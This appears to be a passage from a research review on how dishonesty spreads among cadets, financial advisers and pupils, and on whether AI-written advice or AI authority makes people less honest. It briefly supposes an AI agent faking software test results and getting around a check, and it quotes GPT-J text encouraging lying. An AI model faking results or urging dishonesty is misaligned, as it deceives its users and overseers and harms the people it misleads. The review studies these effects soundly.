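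The researchers also had to assume that cadets prone to cheating were not drawn to particular academies. There are some grounds for this in the admissions system. Candidates need a nomination, usually from a member of Congress, and each member can have only five appointees at an academy at any time. A candidate's chances depend partly on how many of those places are free, so luck may decide which academy someone attends. If assignment were entirely random, cadets' high-school records would be unrelated to those of their cohorts. In the full data they were related, mainly because of the four earliest cohorts. The link was no longer distinguishable from chance when the researchers allowed for trends at each academy or left out those four cohorts, and leaving them out made little difference to the main results.

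Even if both assumptions hold, the estimate is imprecise. The margin of error on 0.61 runs from about 0.39 to 0.83, which corresponds to multipliers between 1.6 and 5.9. A 2005 draft of *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, by Carrell, Malmstrom and West, gave a highest estimate of 0.86. The formula gives a multiplier of about seven for that estimate, but the draft put the top of the range at 3.97.

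Cadets with poor marks seem to have been the most easily influenced. The effect of classmates who had cheated often at high school was close to zero for cadets in the top quarter of their class and 0.58 for those in the bottom quarter. Cadets at the two academies with less cheating were also more likely to report a suspected cheat and less likely to tolerate one. Carrell and colleagues take this as a sign that cheating spread through norms of tolerance, rather than through the hope that an overstretched honour board would miss it. But they compared only three academies, which may differ in many other ways.

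### What the multiplier of three rests on

The academy study relies entirely on graduates' self-reports, sometimes made decades later. Some cohorts may have been more candid than others. Graduates of an especially candid cohort would admit to more cheating both in high school and at the academy, which would look just like contagion. The controls remove steady differences between academies, but not candour specific to one cohort.

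Carrell and colleagues checked the answers as far as they could. At one academy, the number of formal honour cases rose and fell with the amount of cheating that graduates admitted to, at a rate of roughly one case for every three graduates who admitted cheating. When Malmstrom surveyed the same cohorts again in 2004, 28 of 30 groups gave answers that did not differ significantly from the earlier ones. So the answers seem to be stable and to have some relation to what happened. Some cohorts may still have been franker than others, especially at the two academies for which there were no case records. Carrell and colleagues call it a notable weakness that both measures of cheating are self-reported.

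A less obvious problem, which the economist Joshua Angrist warned about in 2014, is that some ways of measuring peer effects can produce them mechanically, even if nobody has influenced anybody. Errors in survey answers can cause this, for example when cadets have no influence on one another but some are more prone to cheating than others. Whether one graduate admits to cheating at high school is a poor guide to how prone that person is, because people forget, lie, or never had the chance to cheat. Over sixty graduates, many of these errors cancel out, so the cohort's average is a much better guide to what its members are like. In a regression that includes both, the average picks up differences in proneness to cheating that the individual answers miss, and the result looks like influence from the cohort.

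The academy figures show how large this distortion could be. Suppose that the true multiplier is 1, that the most dishonest cadets are 32.7 percentage points more likely to cheat at the academy than the most honest ones, and that individual answers capture only 39% of the differences between cadets in the same cohort. The slope on a cadet's own answer would then be 0.327 × 0.39, or 0.128, and the cohort's average would pick up the remaining 0.199. Carrell and colleagues found exactly these slopes, so the formula would again give a multiplier of about 2.6. The example is extreme, since it treats the cohort averages as free of error when each rests on only about 60 replies. It also requires cohorts to differ in how prone to cheating their members were on arrival. But a milder distortion would still inflate the multiplier.

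Carrell and colleagues also calculated the multiplier by dividing the effect of high-school cheating measured across groups by its effect measured across individuals. This gave similar estimates, 2.59 and 3.05, but noisy individual answers inflate this ratio too, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. They report that other researchers who applied this method to crime got multipliers of 1.72 for US counties, 2.8 for states and 8.16 for the whole country. Criminals may well influence people across county lines, which would make the multiplier larger in larger areas. But larger areas also differ in more of the things that affect crime, and the method counts those differences as influence.

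The figure of three is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a measurement. Anyone who uses it to estimate how cheating might add up across a population should also try values close to 1.

### Mergers of financial advisory firms

After regulators expelled Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage with a reputation for fraud, many of its advisers moved to other firms. A 2015 draft of *Is Fraud Contagious?*, by Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, reports that their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. But firms willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may already have been lax. A better test needs advisers and new colleagues who did not choose each other.

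Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, used mergers between financial advisory firms to tell contagion from resemblance. Merging firms often combine their branches in the same city. Suppose both firms have branches in Atlanta and Boston, and only the first firm's Atlanta branch has a history of misconduct. After the merger, the second firm's Atlanta advisers work alongside people with bad records, while its Boston advisers get new colleagues with clean records. The researchers compared groups like these two. Since both groups come from the same firm and go through the same merger, the firm's pay, rules and reasons for merging cannot explain a difference in misconduct between them.

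The study used substantiated customer complaints, more than 26,000 of them between 1999 and 2011, rather than confessions. Dimmock and colleagues counted the new colleagues' misconduct before the merger and the adviser's own misconduct after it. This avoids the reflection problem, because advisers cannot have influenced colleagues they had yet to meet. In the draft, the researchers cite Angrist's warning and say that separating the periods this way avoids some of the mechanical biases.

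Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. The absolute increase is small because misconduct is rare. In the draft, where the increase was 38%, only 1.8% of advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger, so the increase is roughly six more advisers per thousand. The effect was somewhat stronger when a new colleague with a bad record was close to the adviser's age or shared the adviser's ethnicity, though the evidence for this was weaker.

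The comparison assumes that firms do not choose mergers based on fraud-related features of particular branches. *Misconduct Synergies* (Tookes and Yimfor, 2025) reports that merging firms tend to have similar misconduct records. This similarity alone does not bias the comparison, which is made within one firm. But the paper also reports that employees with high misconduct often leave the acquired firm after the merger. If these employees are forced to leave clean branches but stay in tainted ones, misconduct rates could differ between the two even if no one learned misconduct from a coworker. Dimmock and colleagues say in the draft that departures do not bias their results. They report that 12.5% of advisers left acquired firms, compared with 0.5% at the acquiring firms.

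Lax branch managers are a more serious rival explanation. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter estimate in *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct* that individual supervisors explain as much of the variation in misconduct between branches as firms do. An adviser who moves to a branch with a history of misconduct may therefore be influenced by a lax manager rather than by colleagues. Dimmock and colleagues found that the effect hardly changed when they accounted for supervisors who had committed fraud themselves, or when they left all supervisors out of the sample. These tests could still miss lax supervisors with clean records. The researchers' comparison of newcomers with existing advisers is stronger evidence against this explanation. Advisers from the acquired firm usually move into the other firm's branches, where the existing managers and controls probably stay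 in place. If lax management explained the result, it should mainly affect those newcomers, but the effect was about as large for the advisers who were already there.

They also ran a placebo test, in which a computer randomly assigned advisers to branches of their merged firm 5,000 times. The real regression estimate was 0.330, and the largest of the 5,000 random ones was 0.155. The result is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance and must be related to the branches that advisers actually joined. But the test cannot show whether the cause was the people at those branches or something else, such as customers who had learned to complain.

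*How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018), an article for managers, estimates that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases through spread. That makes a multiplier of 1.59, and a b of about 0.37 in the formula. Although the numbers match, b and the 37% increase measure different things. The 37% compares advisers whose new colleagues had a history of misconduct with advisers whose new colleagues did not, while b is how many percentage points an adviser's chance of misconduct rises when the rate among colleagues rises by one point.

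The multiplier also needs the same assumption here as at the academies. Coworkers with a history of misconduct may no longer cheat anyone, but they may still bring fierce competition or contempt for clients, which Dimmock and colleagues mention as norms that advisers could absorb. If an adviser picked up contempt from them, that would still be a peer effect, but it would not multiply in the way the formula assumes.

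### Teachers who break the grading rules

Cadets and advisers learn from equals, but *When Teachers Break the Rules* (Lavy and Shayo, 2026) looks at people in authority. It uses records of about 3.7 million exams taken by 362,000 Israeli pupils who finished school between 1998 and 2002. A pupil's final mark in most subjects is the average of a mark from the school and a mark from a national exam that outsiders grade. If a school's marks for a subject are far above or below the national ones, the education ministry treats this as a violation and punishes the school. Lavy and Shayo counted a gap of ten points or more as a sign of rule-breaking. By that measure, teachers had been too lenient for 21% of exams and too harsh for 2.5%.

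They measured pupils' cheating by disqualifications from the national exam, which happened in 0.5% of cases. Because the same pupil has different teachers in different subjects, they could compare each pupil's exams with one another. This removes anything constant about the pupil, such as a general willingness to cheat or a reputation that draws invigilators' attention. They also controlled for differences between schools and between exams, and used each subject's grading gap from the year before, so that teachers could not have been reacting to these pupils.

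Pupils were more likely to cheat in subjects where the grading had been too harsh. The chance of disqualification rose by 0.23 to 0.26 percentage points, about half the usual rate. Lenient grading made no difference on average. If pupils simply learned from their teachers that rules don't matter, both harsh and lenient grading should have increased cheating. Lavy and Shayo suggest that pupils also respond to how their teachers treat them. In their account, pupils who feel wronged by a harsh teacher take revenge or stop caring about the consequences for the school, which adds to any imitation. Gratitude toward a lenient teacher works against imitation and may cancel it out.

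They support this by comparing communities. In places where more than half of the population shared the four most common surnames, which suggests close family ties, lenient grading reduced disqualifications by 0.79 points and harsh grading raised them by 2.4. Elsewhere, lenient grading raised disqualifications by 0.06 points and harsh grading by 0.15. Only about 9,000 of the pupils lived in the close-knit places, so the estimates for those places are much less precise. Other measures of how close-knit a community was, such as how many pupils lived in the same postal district, showed a similar pattern.

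This shows that teachers cause cheating only if nothing else about a subject at a given school affects both the grading gap and the disqualifications. Long-standing cheating could affect both. If pupils at one school regularly cheat in the national maths exam and mostly get away with it, their national marks will be too high, and the school's own marks will look harsh by comparison even if the teacher grades correctly. If the habit lasts for years, the next year's pupils will also be more likely to get caught in maths than in other subjects. Neither using the previous year's gap nor comparing a pupil's exams with one another rules this out.

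The same habit could help explain the results for lenient teachers. Cheating in the national exam narrows the gap between generous school marks and the national ones, so the subjects that still look lenient would tend to be those with less cheating. This distortion should be strongest where cheating is most common, and disqualifications were more common in the close-knit communities. But moving a school's average by ten points would take a great deal of successful cheating. Following the same subject at the same school through a change of teacher would be a better test, because the grading should change with the teacher while the pupils' habits stay the same.

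## Does advice written by AI make people less honest?

AI-written advice to lie can make people less honest, at least in a simple die-roll task. Advice is easier to study than the influence of classmates and colleagues because researchers can randomly assign what each person reads. When Leib and colleagues did this, an AI's encouragement to lie had about as much effect as a person's. Newer experiments let people talk with an AI model instead of reading a single text. In one, the conversations shifted people's judgments of moral dilemmas, but in another they had no detectable effect on how much of a cash prize people gave to charity.

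### Eighty pieces of advice

Leib and colleagues first recruited 367 people online to write advice for readers who would then do the die-roll task. Some advisers had to encourage honesty and others dishonesty. They could earn £3 if a reader followed their advice, which for those encouraging dishonesty meant reporting a six. They had to write at least 50 words, without mentioning any number or revealing that they might gain.

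The researchers then trained one version of GPT-J, an open-source language model with six billion parameters, on the honest advice and another on the dishonest advice. Each version produced about 150 new texts.

To make the human and AI advice comparable, the researchers screened both in the same way. They dropped texts of more than 100 words and drew a random sample of the rest. Two coders who knew nothing about the experiment checked that each text was coherent, gave clear advice of the intended kind and followed the writing rules. Each text also had to score at least 50 on the grammar checker Grammarly. From the texts that passed, the researchers randomly drew 20 of each of four kinds: honest and dishonest advice from people, and honest and dishonest advice from GPT-J. One of the AI texts included the line "there's no harm in being a little bit dishonest", and others stressed that nobody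 would find out.

Next, 1,817 other people took part online, in nine randomly assigned groups of about 200. One group read no advice. Everyone else read one text. Four of these eight groups knew whether a person or an AI had written it, and the other four knew only that the two were equally likely. Participants then did the die-roll task, which paid 50p per point, up to £3 for a six, though only one participant in ten received this money.

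### Why "15%" understates the effect

If everyone reported honestly, the average report would be 3.5 and one in six would be a six. The table shows what people reported when they read no advice or did not know who had written it. The figures come from the preprint by Leib and colleagues, and the journal version rounds some of them up by 0.01. The last column applies the formula for full liars to the share of sixes.

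| Advice | Average report | Share of sixes | Full liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.65% | 4.8% |
| To lie, from AI | 4.59 | 32.44% | 18.9% |
| To lie, from a person | 4.58 | 38.91% | 26.7% |
| To be honest, from AI | 4.00 | 21.93% | 6.3% |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.28% | 3.1% |

When the AI advised people to lie, the average report rose from 3.98 to 4.59. Honest reports would have averaged 3.5, so the excess that reflects lying more than doubled, from 0.48 to 1.09. Leib and colleagues put the effect at 15% because they compared it with the full 3.98 rather than with the excess over 3.5.

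The percentage also depends on how the die is numbered. With faces numbered 0 to 5, the same lies would have raised the average by 20%, and with faces numbered 101 to 106, by less than 1%. It makes more sense to compare the excess with its maximum of 2.5, which would occur if everybody reported a six. The excess was 19% of that maximum among people without advice and 44% among people who had read the AI's advice to lie.

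The share of sixes gives a similar result. Of the 213 people without advice, 44 reported a six, and the formula gives (0.2065 − 0.1667) × 6/5, or 4.8% full liars. After the AI's advice to lie, 73 of 225 did, which gives 18.9%. The advice therefore added about 14 full liars per 100 readers, although with groups this small the true number could be from about 4 to 24.

Full liars, who report a six whatever they roll, account for less than half of the dishonesty. They claim 2.5 points more than an honest person on average, so a group with 18.9% full liars would average 0.47 points more than an honest group. The actual difference was 1.09, which leaves 0.62 for people who told smaller lies, such as reporting a two as a five. Among people without advice, full liars account for 0.12 and smaller lies for 0.36, so the advice seems to have increased both.

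Human advice and AI advice raised the average by almost the same amount. But the experiment could rule out only a difference of more than about 0.3 points between them, which is half the size of the effect. People also reported more sixes after human advice than after AI advice, though this could be due to chance.

Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the main results, including when they varied the statistical methods. They did not recruit new participants, so their work can't show whether repeating the experiment would produce the same results.

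### Does it help to know that an AI wrote the advice?

Knowing that advice came from an AI did not make people more careful in this experiment. Readers of the AI's advice to lie reported 4.59 on average when they did not know the source and 4.61 when they did. In a further analysis by Leib and colleagues, a model based only on the kind of advice fitted the data at least ten times better than any model that included its source or the disclosure. Greater care is one hope behind disclosure rules such as the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which required chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

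People couldn't tell AI text from human text by themselves either. Leib and colleagues offered a bonus for guessing who had written the text, and 401 of 803 people guessed correctly, almost exactly half. People guessed "AI" about 57% of the time whoever had written the text, which is why they were right about 57% of the AI texts but only 43% of the human ones.

The disclosure was mild, however. People who were not told the source still knew there was an even chance that it was an AI. Those who were told also learned that the AI had been trained on other participants' advice, so they may have read its text as a summary of what people like them would say. Nobody was told that the human advisers could profit from their lies. A warning about an adviser's motives might work better than a label naming the source.

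### Why did advice to be honest fail?

Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Leib and colleagues suggest that people follow an AI's advice when it fits what they already want to do. Someone tempted to lie may welcome permission, but following advice to be honest would only reduce their payment.

The coders also passed some bad texts among those meant to encourage honesty. One from GPT-J included the claim that "the computer can see everything", which readers who had rolled their own die in private knew was false. Another included a request to make sure that two dice showed the same number, although the task used only one die. A human adviser who was supposed to encourage honesty pointed out that there was no penalty for a false report.

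It is also possible that honest advice helped a little. The four groups that read it reported an average of 0.02 points less than people without advice, with a margin of error of about 0.23 points. Since the excess without advice was only 0.48 points, honest advice could have prevented up to half of the lying without the experiment detecting it. These texts did not eliminate the lying, but better ones might still reduce it.

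Lying did not increase after people read the honest texts, so the increase after the dishonest texts must come from their content rather than from reading a text before the task.

### Norms, excuses and blame

After reporting their number, participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate, common and justifiable it was to report a higher number than one had rolled. All three ratings were higher after the AI's advice to lie than without advice. Ratings were 34 versus 25 for appropriate (the injunctive norm) and 75 versus 66 for common (the descriptive norm). Justifiability differed most, at 41 versus 29. Human advice affected the ratings similarly.

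When Leib and colleagues controlled for participants' ratings of how common and justifiable lying is, the gap in reports between readers of dishonest and honest AI advice shrank from 0.59 to 0.40. The advice may have worked partly by changing people's views of lying. However, participants gave their ratings after reporting, and someone who has just rolled a two and reported a six has a motive to call lying common and justifiable. Leib and colleagues therefore draw no causal conclusion. Random assignment shows that the advice changed both the reports and the ratings, but not which changed first. To find out, researchers could ask some readers for their ratings without having them roll the die.

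The weakest explanation is probably that people came to see lying as more common. Abeler and colleagues had shifted such beliefs by much more than the nine points seen here without making people report higher numbers, so this change is unlikely to explain much.

Participants didn't shift much blame to the adviser either. On a scale from 0 (they alone were responsible) to 100 (the adviser was), the average was 28 for AI advice and 27 for human advice. If people lied because they could pass on the blame, those who had read advice to lie should have blamed the adviser more. But among readers of AI advice who did not know its source, the average was 26 after advice to lie and 24 after advice to be honest, a difference that chance could easily explain. Justification is therefore the most plausible of the explanations Leib and colleagues measured, though their data can't confirm it.

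Bad advice partly excuses bad behavior in other people's eyes. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 so that a charity got 40. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or from a person. Another 633 people evaluated the choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each one. They spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish choices made without advice, 4.34 on those made after selfish advice and 6.12 on those made against generous advice. Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from GPT-4 or a person. However, the choices were selfish but not dishonest, and the evaluators judged every combination of advice and choice, which may have drawn their attention to the advice.

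### The earlier experiment with GPT-2

The closest thing to a replication of the GPT-J experiment is an earlier one by the same team. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Their 1,572 participants played a two-player game. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that report, then rolled and reported too. Both earned money only if the reported numbers matched, and higher pairs paid more. Only the first player read advice.

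First players reported 4.22 on average without advice, 4.99 after the AI's advice to lie and 4.22 after its advice to be honest. The advice to lie about doubled the excess over 3.5, the average expected from honest reports. Knowing the source of the advice again made no difference. People lied more in this game even without advice, perhaps because a high report could also help the other player.

Both experiments found that advice to lie roughly doubled dishonesty, while advice to be honest had no measurable effect. GPT-2 could write advice that increased dishonesty, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a very capable model. It isn't hard to write a few sentences that encourage someone to take money when nobody will notice. But the same researchers designed both experiments along similar lines, so a repeat by an independent team would be stronger confirmation.

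### What if the advisers want readers to be well paid?

Advisers in the dishonest groups earned their bonus only if the reader reported a six, which may have led them to write unusually pushy advice. Leib and colleagues therefore ran four more groups alongside the GPT-J experiment, with texts by advisers who earned whatever their reader earned and could recommend what they liked. Of the 20 human texts they used, 16 encouraged dishonesty, as did 11 of the 20 that GPT-J wrote after training on advice from these advisers.

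The human texts raised reports by 0.59 points compared with no advice when readers did not know the source, and by 0.48 when they did. The AI texts raised them by 0.27 with the source hidden, which could be due to chance, and by 0.58 with the source disclosed. So advice can increase lying even if the adviser has no special interest in a six. Oddly, the same AI texts had about twice the effect once readers knew their source. This may be a fluke, since nothing like it happened in the main experiment, but it gives no reason to think that disclosure protects people.

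### From one text to everyday advice

Participants read one text before rolling a die, which is very different from asking a chatbot for help. They had not asked for advice, but the researchers gave it to them "to help you with your decision", so some may have concluded that the researchers didn't mind if they lied. That would inflate the effect of advice to lie, whether the advice came from a human or an AI.

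The stakes were also tiny. Only one participant in ten received the money, so reporting a six after rolling a one was worth 25p on average, and no identifiable person lost out. Someone deciding whether to cheat on their taxes has more to gain and more to lose, and it isn't clear whether advice would matter more or less in that case.

GPT-J is also old by current standards. It could not respond to a reader's doubts, and people had removed its worst texts. A current model could tailor its arguments to the person and answer objections, which might make it more persuasive. On the other hand, Leib and colleagues trained GPT-J specifically to encourage lying. Their experiment measured how such advice affects people who read it, but not how often ordinary chatbots give it.

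Finally, participants reported their number soon after reading the text. Nobody checked whether they were any less honest the next day.

### Conversations about moral dilemmas

An experiment on moral judgment followed people for three weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o, one set to argue that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other to argue for whatever has the best overall consequences. After judging 20 dilemmas alone, 124 people returned a week later to discuss them with one of the chatbots. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

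In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, and in the other half it would not. This allows researchers to separate two tendencies that a simple count of answers would mix up. Let U be the chance that a person judges an act by its consequences, and D the chance that, when they don't, they follow a rule against causing harm. They will then reject a harmful act with probability

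U + (1 − U)D if it does more harm than good, and

(1 − U)D if it does more good than harm.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D. Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts that do more harm than good, and five out of ten that do more good than harm, has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83.

People moved towards the view their chatbot defended. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

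Lyu and colleagues interpret this as a lasting change in people's moral outlook. But participants judged the same dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbot, so they may have remembered some of its arguments or their own answers. In a second experiment, 274 Americans also answered questions about policies the chatbots had not discussed, such as compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues found that the rule-minded chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, and that people more attached to rules were less willing to support these policies. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no such indirect effect on policy views. However, the researchers randomly assigned people a chatbot, not an attachment to rules, so other differences between people could explain part of the link between that attachment and their policy views.

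Neither experiment measured lying, and changing one's mind about an imaginary dilemma has no real consequences. But the results suggest that an AI's influence on moral judgment can last for weeks if its responses consistently support one side over a long series of conversations.

### Conversations about real money

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a current model changes what people do with money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, a second with another participant, and a third decided alone.

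People gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. The AI group gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, with a margin of error of almost £6, so talking to the AI could have cut donations by as much as a third or raised them slightly. Maier and colleagues describe the evidence that it made no difference as weak.

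Participants clearly preferred the AI as an adviser, rating it more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, who wrote about an eighth as many words. So people can think highly of an AI's advice without acting any differently. This matters when interpreting studies that rely on what people say they would do. For example, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict, which doesn't establish that they would do less to repair it.

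### Why do the results differ?

The most likely reason is that the AI in the donation study mostly agreed with what people already wanted to do, which gave them little reason to change their minds. Leib and colleagues had trained GPT-J to encourage either lying or honesty, and Lyu and colleagues had told GPT-4o which moral view to defend. Maier and colleagues only asked their model to advise on the decision and stay on topic. It affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers put the same decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

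People had also named a donation amount before the chat began. That amount strongly predicted their final donation, and having stated it may have made them reluctant to change it. Participants in the die-roll experiments had made no such commitment before they read the advice.

Money may also affect whether people follow advice. When advisers in the donation study suggested an amount, it was on average £8 to £11 more than people in their group gave, so following the advice would often have cost people money. In the die-roll experiments, people followed advice only when it earned them more money. If this pattern is general, we should expect an AI to be better at talking people into dishonesty than out of it. The donation study is a poor test of this, though, because keeping a prize breaks no rule, so people hardly need an excuse to do it.

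Differences in what advisers write could also explain why some researchers find that human advice has more effect than AI advice. In a draft of *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), people cooperated and gave more in economic games after advice from a person than from an AI. In the published version, Babin and Chauhan (2026) report that human advisers appealed more to norms, while the AI wrote more about risk and strategy. People may therefore have responded to the arguments rather than to who made them. Leib and colleagues chose human and AI texts that were as comparable as possible, and found no difference in their effects.

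Nobody appears to have repeated the die-roll experiment with new participants and a current model. In a good version, the model would argue for lying in a live conversation with some participants, argue for honesty with others and stay neutral with the rest. All of them could then return weeks later to roll the die again without any advice.

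## Do people take their cue from an AI as they do from a person?

Sometimes they do, but nobody seems to have tested the most relevant case, in which people watch an AI cheat and then get the same chance themselves. In related experiments, people followed a pointless rule as often when ChatGPT had chosen it as when a person had. They also cooperated about as much in groups with a member labelled as an AI as in groups without one, but they were less willing to obey an AI boss than a human one. Most of these experiments concern obedience, cooperation or fairness rather than honesty.

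In the die-roll experiment, advice to lie had about as much effect when it came from an AI as when it came from a person. But advice may work just by giving people an excuse to lie, and it is less obvious why an AI's own conduct should influence anyone.

### Why an AI's example might count for little or a lot

A norm is a belief about people, so a student who sees a classmate cheat learns something about other students. Seeing an AI agent fake software test results is not evidence about other students, and it is poor evidence about the risk of punishment, because an AI doesn't get expelled or fined.

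This argument assumes that bad examples work mainly by changing what people believe about each other. That is doubtful, because Abeler and colleagues changed those beliefs without changing how much people lied. Examples can also teach a technique or provide an excuse, and an AI could do both. An agent that gets around a check shows its user how to do it, and a student whose rivals all use AI to cheat may feel entitled to do the same.

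An AI should also, arguably, influence people more than any one person does. Language models learn from text by a huge number of people, so users may take an answer as a summary of what people in general think. A classmate who says that everyone cheats could be wrong or lying, but users would find it hard to dismiss what they see as a summary of millions of opinions.

The argument is partly right about the models. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) reviews research in which models' answers approximated the spread of human opinion "surprisingly well" in many surveys, including on moral questions. But researchers get that spread by asking a model the same question many times and counting the answers, whereas a user usually asks once. Suppose 60% of people approve of padding an expense claim, and a model's answers match that figure.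 A user who asks once has a 60% chance of getting an approving answer, and can't tell from it whether 60% or 95% of people approve. Developers also train chatbots to avoid certain answers, so a reply may reflect a company's policy more than public opinion.

It is less clear that users think of a chatbot as speaking for many people. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that they can easily take its advice for "neutral reason" or "the scientific consensus", and cites research in which people saw algorithms as less self-interested than humans. But people can consider advice neutral without thinking that it represents anyone's opinion. The die-roll experiment with GPT-J provides an indirect test. Some readers knew that the AI had learned from other participants' advice, so they had reason to take its text as the view of many people like themselves. In the main comparison, the text influenced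 them no more than it influenced other readers.

Even if users do treat what chatbots say as reflecting public opinion, this would apply much less to an agent's own cheating than to what a chatbot writes about cheating, because an agent that fakes a test result isn't summarising anyone's opinion.

### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people obey a rule that an AI has chosen. They showed 977 Americans 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin vanished every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus, which happened after 12 seconds. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Anyone who obeyed gave up at least $1.20 of a possible $2, although the researchers paid participants for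 only one of several tasks, chosen at random.

About half the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the rest read that another user of the recruitment website had. The rule was the same in both cases, and 64.3% followed it when it came from ChatGPT, compared with 63.9% when it came from a person. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 6.7 percentage points, the limit the researchers had set for a negligible difference.

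Participants noticed who chose the rule. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated their closeness to ChatGPT at 3.9 on average and to another user at 5.7. Those with ChatGPT's rule were also less inclined to agree that it came from a real person.

This may not mean that people accept an AI as an authority. In earlier work, the same team found similar levels of obedience whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, an opponent or a stranger. Perhaps people respond to being given a rule and hardly care who made it. Participants may also have assumed that the researchers, who built the task, wanted them to follow the rule.

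Participants' willingness to follow the rule depended much more on what other people did than on whether ChatGPT or a person had chosen it. The researchers also asked participants, with money at stake, whether they would follow the rule if various shares of the others did. When ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 44% said they would if at most a fifth of the others followed it, and 66% if more than four fifths did. The figures for the rule a person had chosen were 47% and 70%. Disapproval had an even larger effect. As the share of others who disapproved of rule-breaking rose from at most a fifth to more than four fifths, willingness to follow ChatGPT's rule rose from 44% to 74%.

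People who felt closer to whoever had chosen the rule, whether ChatGPT or a person, were more willing to follow it in these hypothetical cases. Suri and colleagues interpret this as a stronger response to what others do and think, but their figures suggest that these people were more compliant in general and hardly more sensitive to disapproval. Among people with ChatGPT's rule, those who felt closer to ChatGPT were 14 points more willing to comply when few others disapproved of rule-breaking and 15 points more willing when nearly everyone did. They also believed more strongly that people should follow rules, which could explain the difference even if closeness had no effect. In the coin task itself, closeness had no clear effect.

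The experiment shows that people don't disregard a rule just because it comes from an AI. It does not test whether they would treat an AI's permission to break a rule in the same way. It also does not involve dishonesty, since participants who broke the rule neither lied nor took anything from anyone.

### An AI in the group

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, looked at conduct instead of commands by putting people in groups of four for a ten-round sharing game. Each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Each token contributed returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the player who gave it. If everyone gave everything, each player would end the round with 150 tokens, but a player who gave nothing while the others gave everything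 would end it with 212.5.

One of the four players was always a computer program. Some groups knew it was an AI, and others believed it was a person. The program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average from the previous round. The final sample had 236 human participants.

Labeling one group member as an AI made almost no difference to how much people gave. With or without the label, they gave about 40 to 50 tokens at the start and 30 to 40 by the end. The researchers estimate that any real difference is unlikely to exceed about four tokens. Nearly a fifth of participants had doubts about who was in their group, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

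The program's strategy had no significant effect either, so the study doesn't show that people respond to what an AI does rather than to what it is. The paper's subtitle says that behaviour rather than identity drives cooperation, but the study found this only for the rest of the group's combined giving. Participants gave more when the other three members had given more in the previous round, and two of those three were people. Participants saw only the total in the pot, so they couldn't tell what the AI had contributed.

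The analysis could also have missed an effect of the program's strategy. It held constant what the rest of the group had given in the previous round, and a generous or selfish program could influence people mainly by changing that amount. However, the plain averages do not suggest a large effect. Groups with the most generous program gave slightly more than the rest, but groups with the selfish program gave more than groups with the program that matched the average.

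The result is about cooperation in a group that is mostly human. It suggests that people don't stop responding to a group because one member is an AI, but it can't show whether they would follow an AI's example that they could see. Mutzner and colleagues suggest the human majority may matter, because people in a 2025 experiment by Makovi and co-authors cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

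### Orders and advice from an AI boss

People seem less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports this result consistently across four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, including one with real incentives. The researchers attribute the difference partly to people seeing less of a mind in an AI. They tested this explanation by varying how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have, first with two AI supervisors and then with two human ones.

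People also follow an AI boss less when it recommends doing good, so their resistance to immoral orders from machines may not be specific to immorality. In *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors* (2025), Xu, Zhao and Yu report six experiments in which 1,642 people imagined working for a company. An earlier version, *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (2024), describes the first experiment in detail. Participants said how many weekend hours a year they would give to environmental volunteering. They then read an email recommending 416 hours, sent by a supervisor who was either a Manager Wang or an algorithm called CSD300, and could change their answer.

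The researchers scored compliance as

(final hours − initial hours) / (416 − initial hours).

Someone who moved from 216 hours to 316 would score 0.5, having gone half the way. The average score was 0.67 with the human supervisor and 0.34 with the algorithm.

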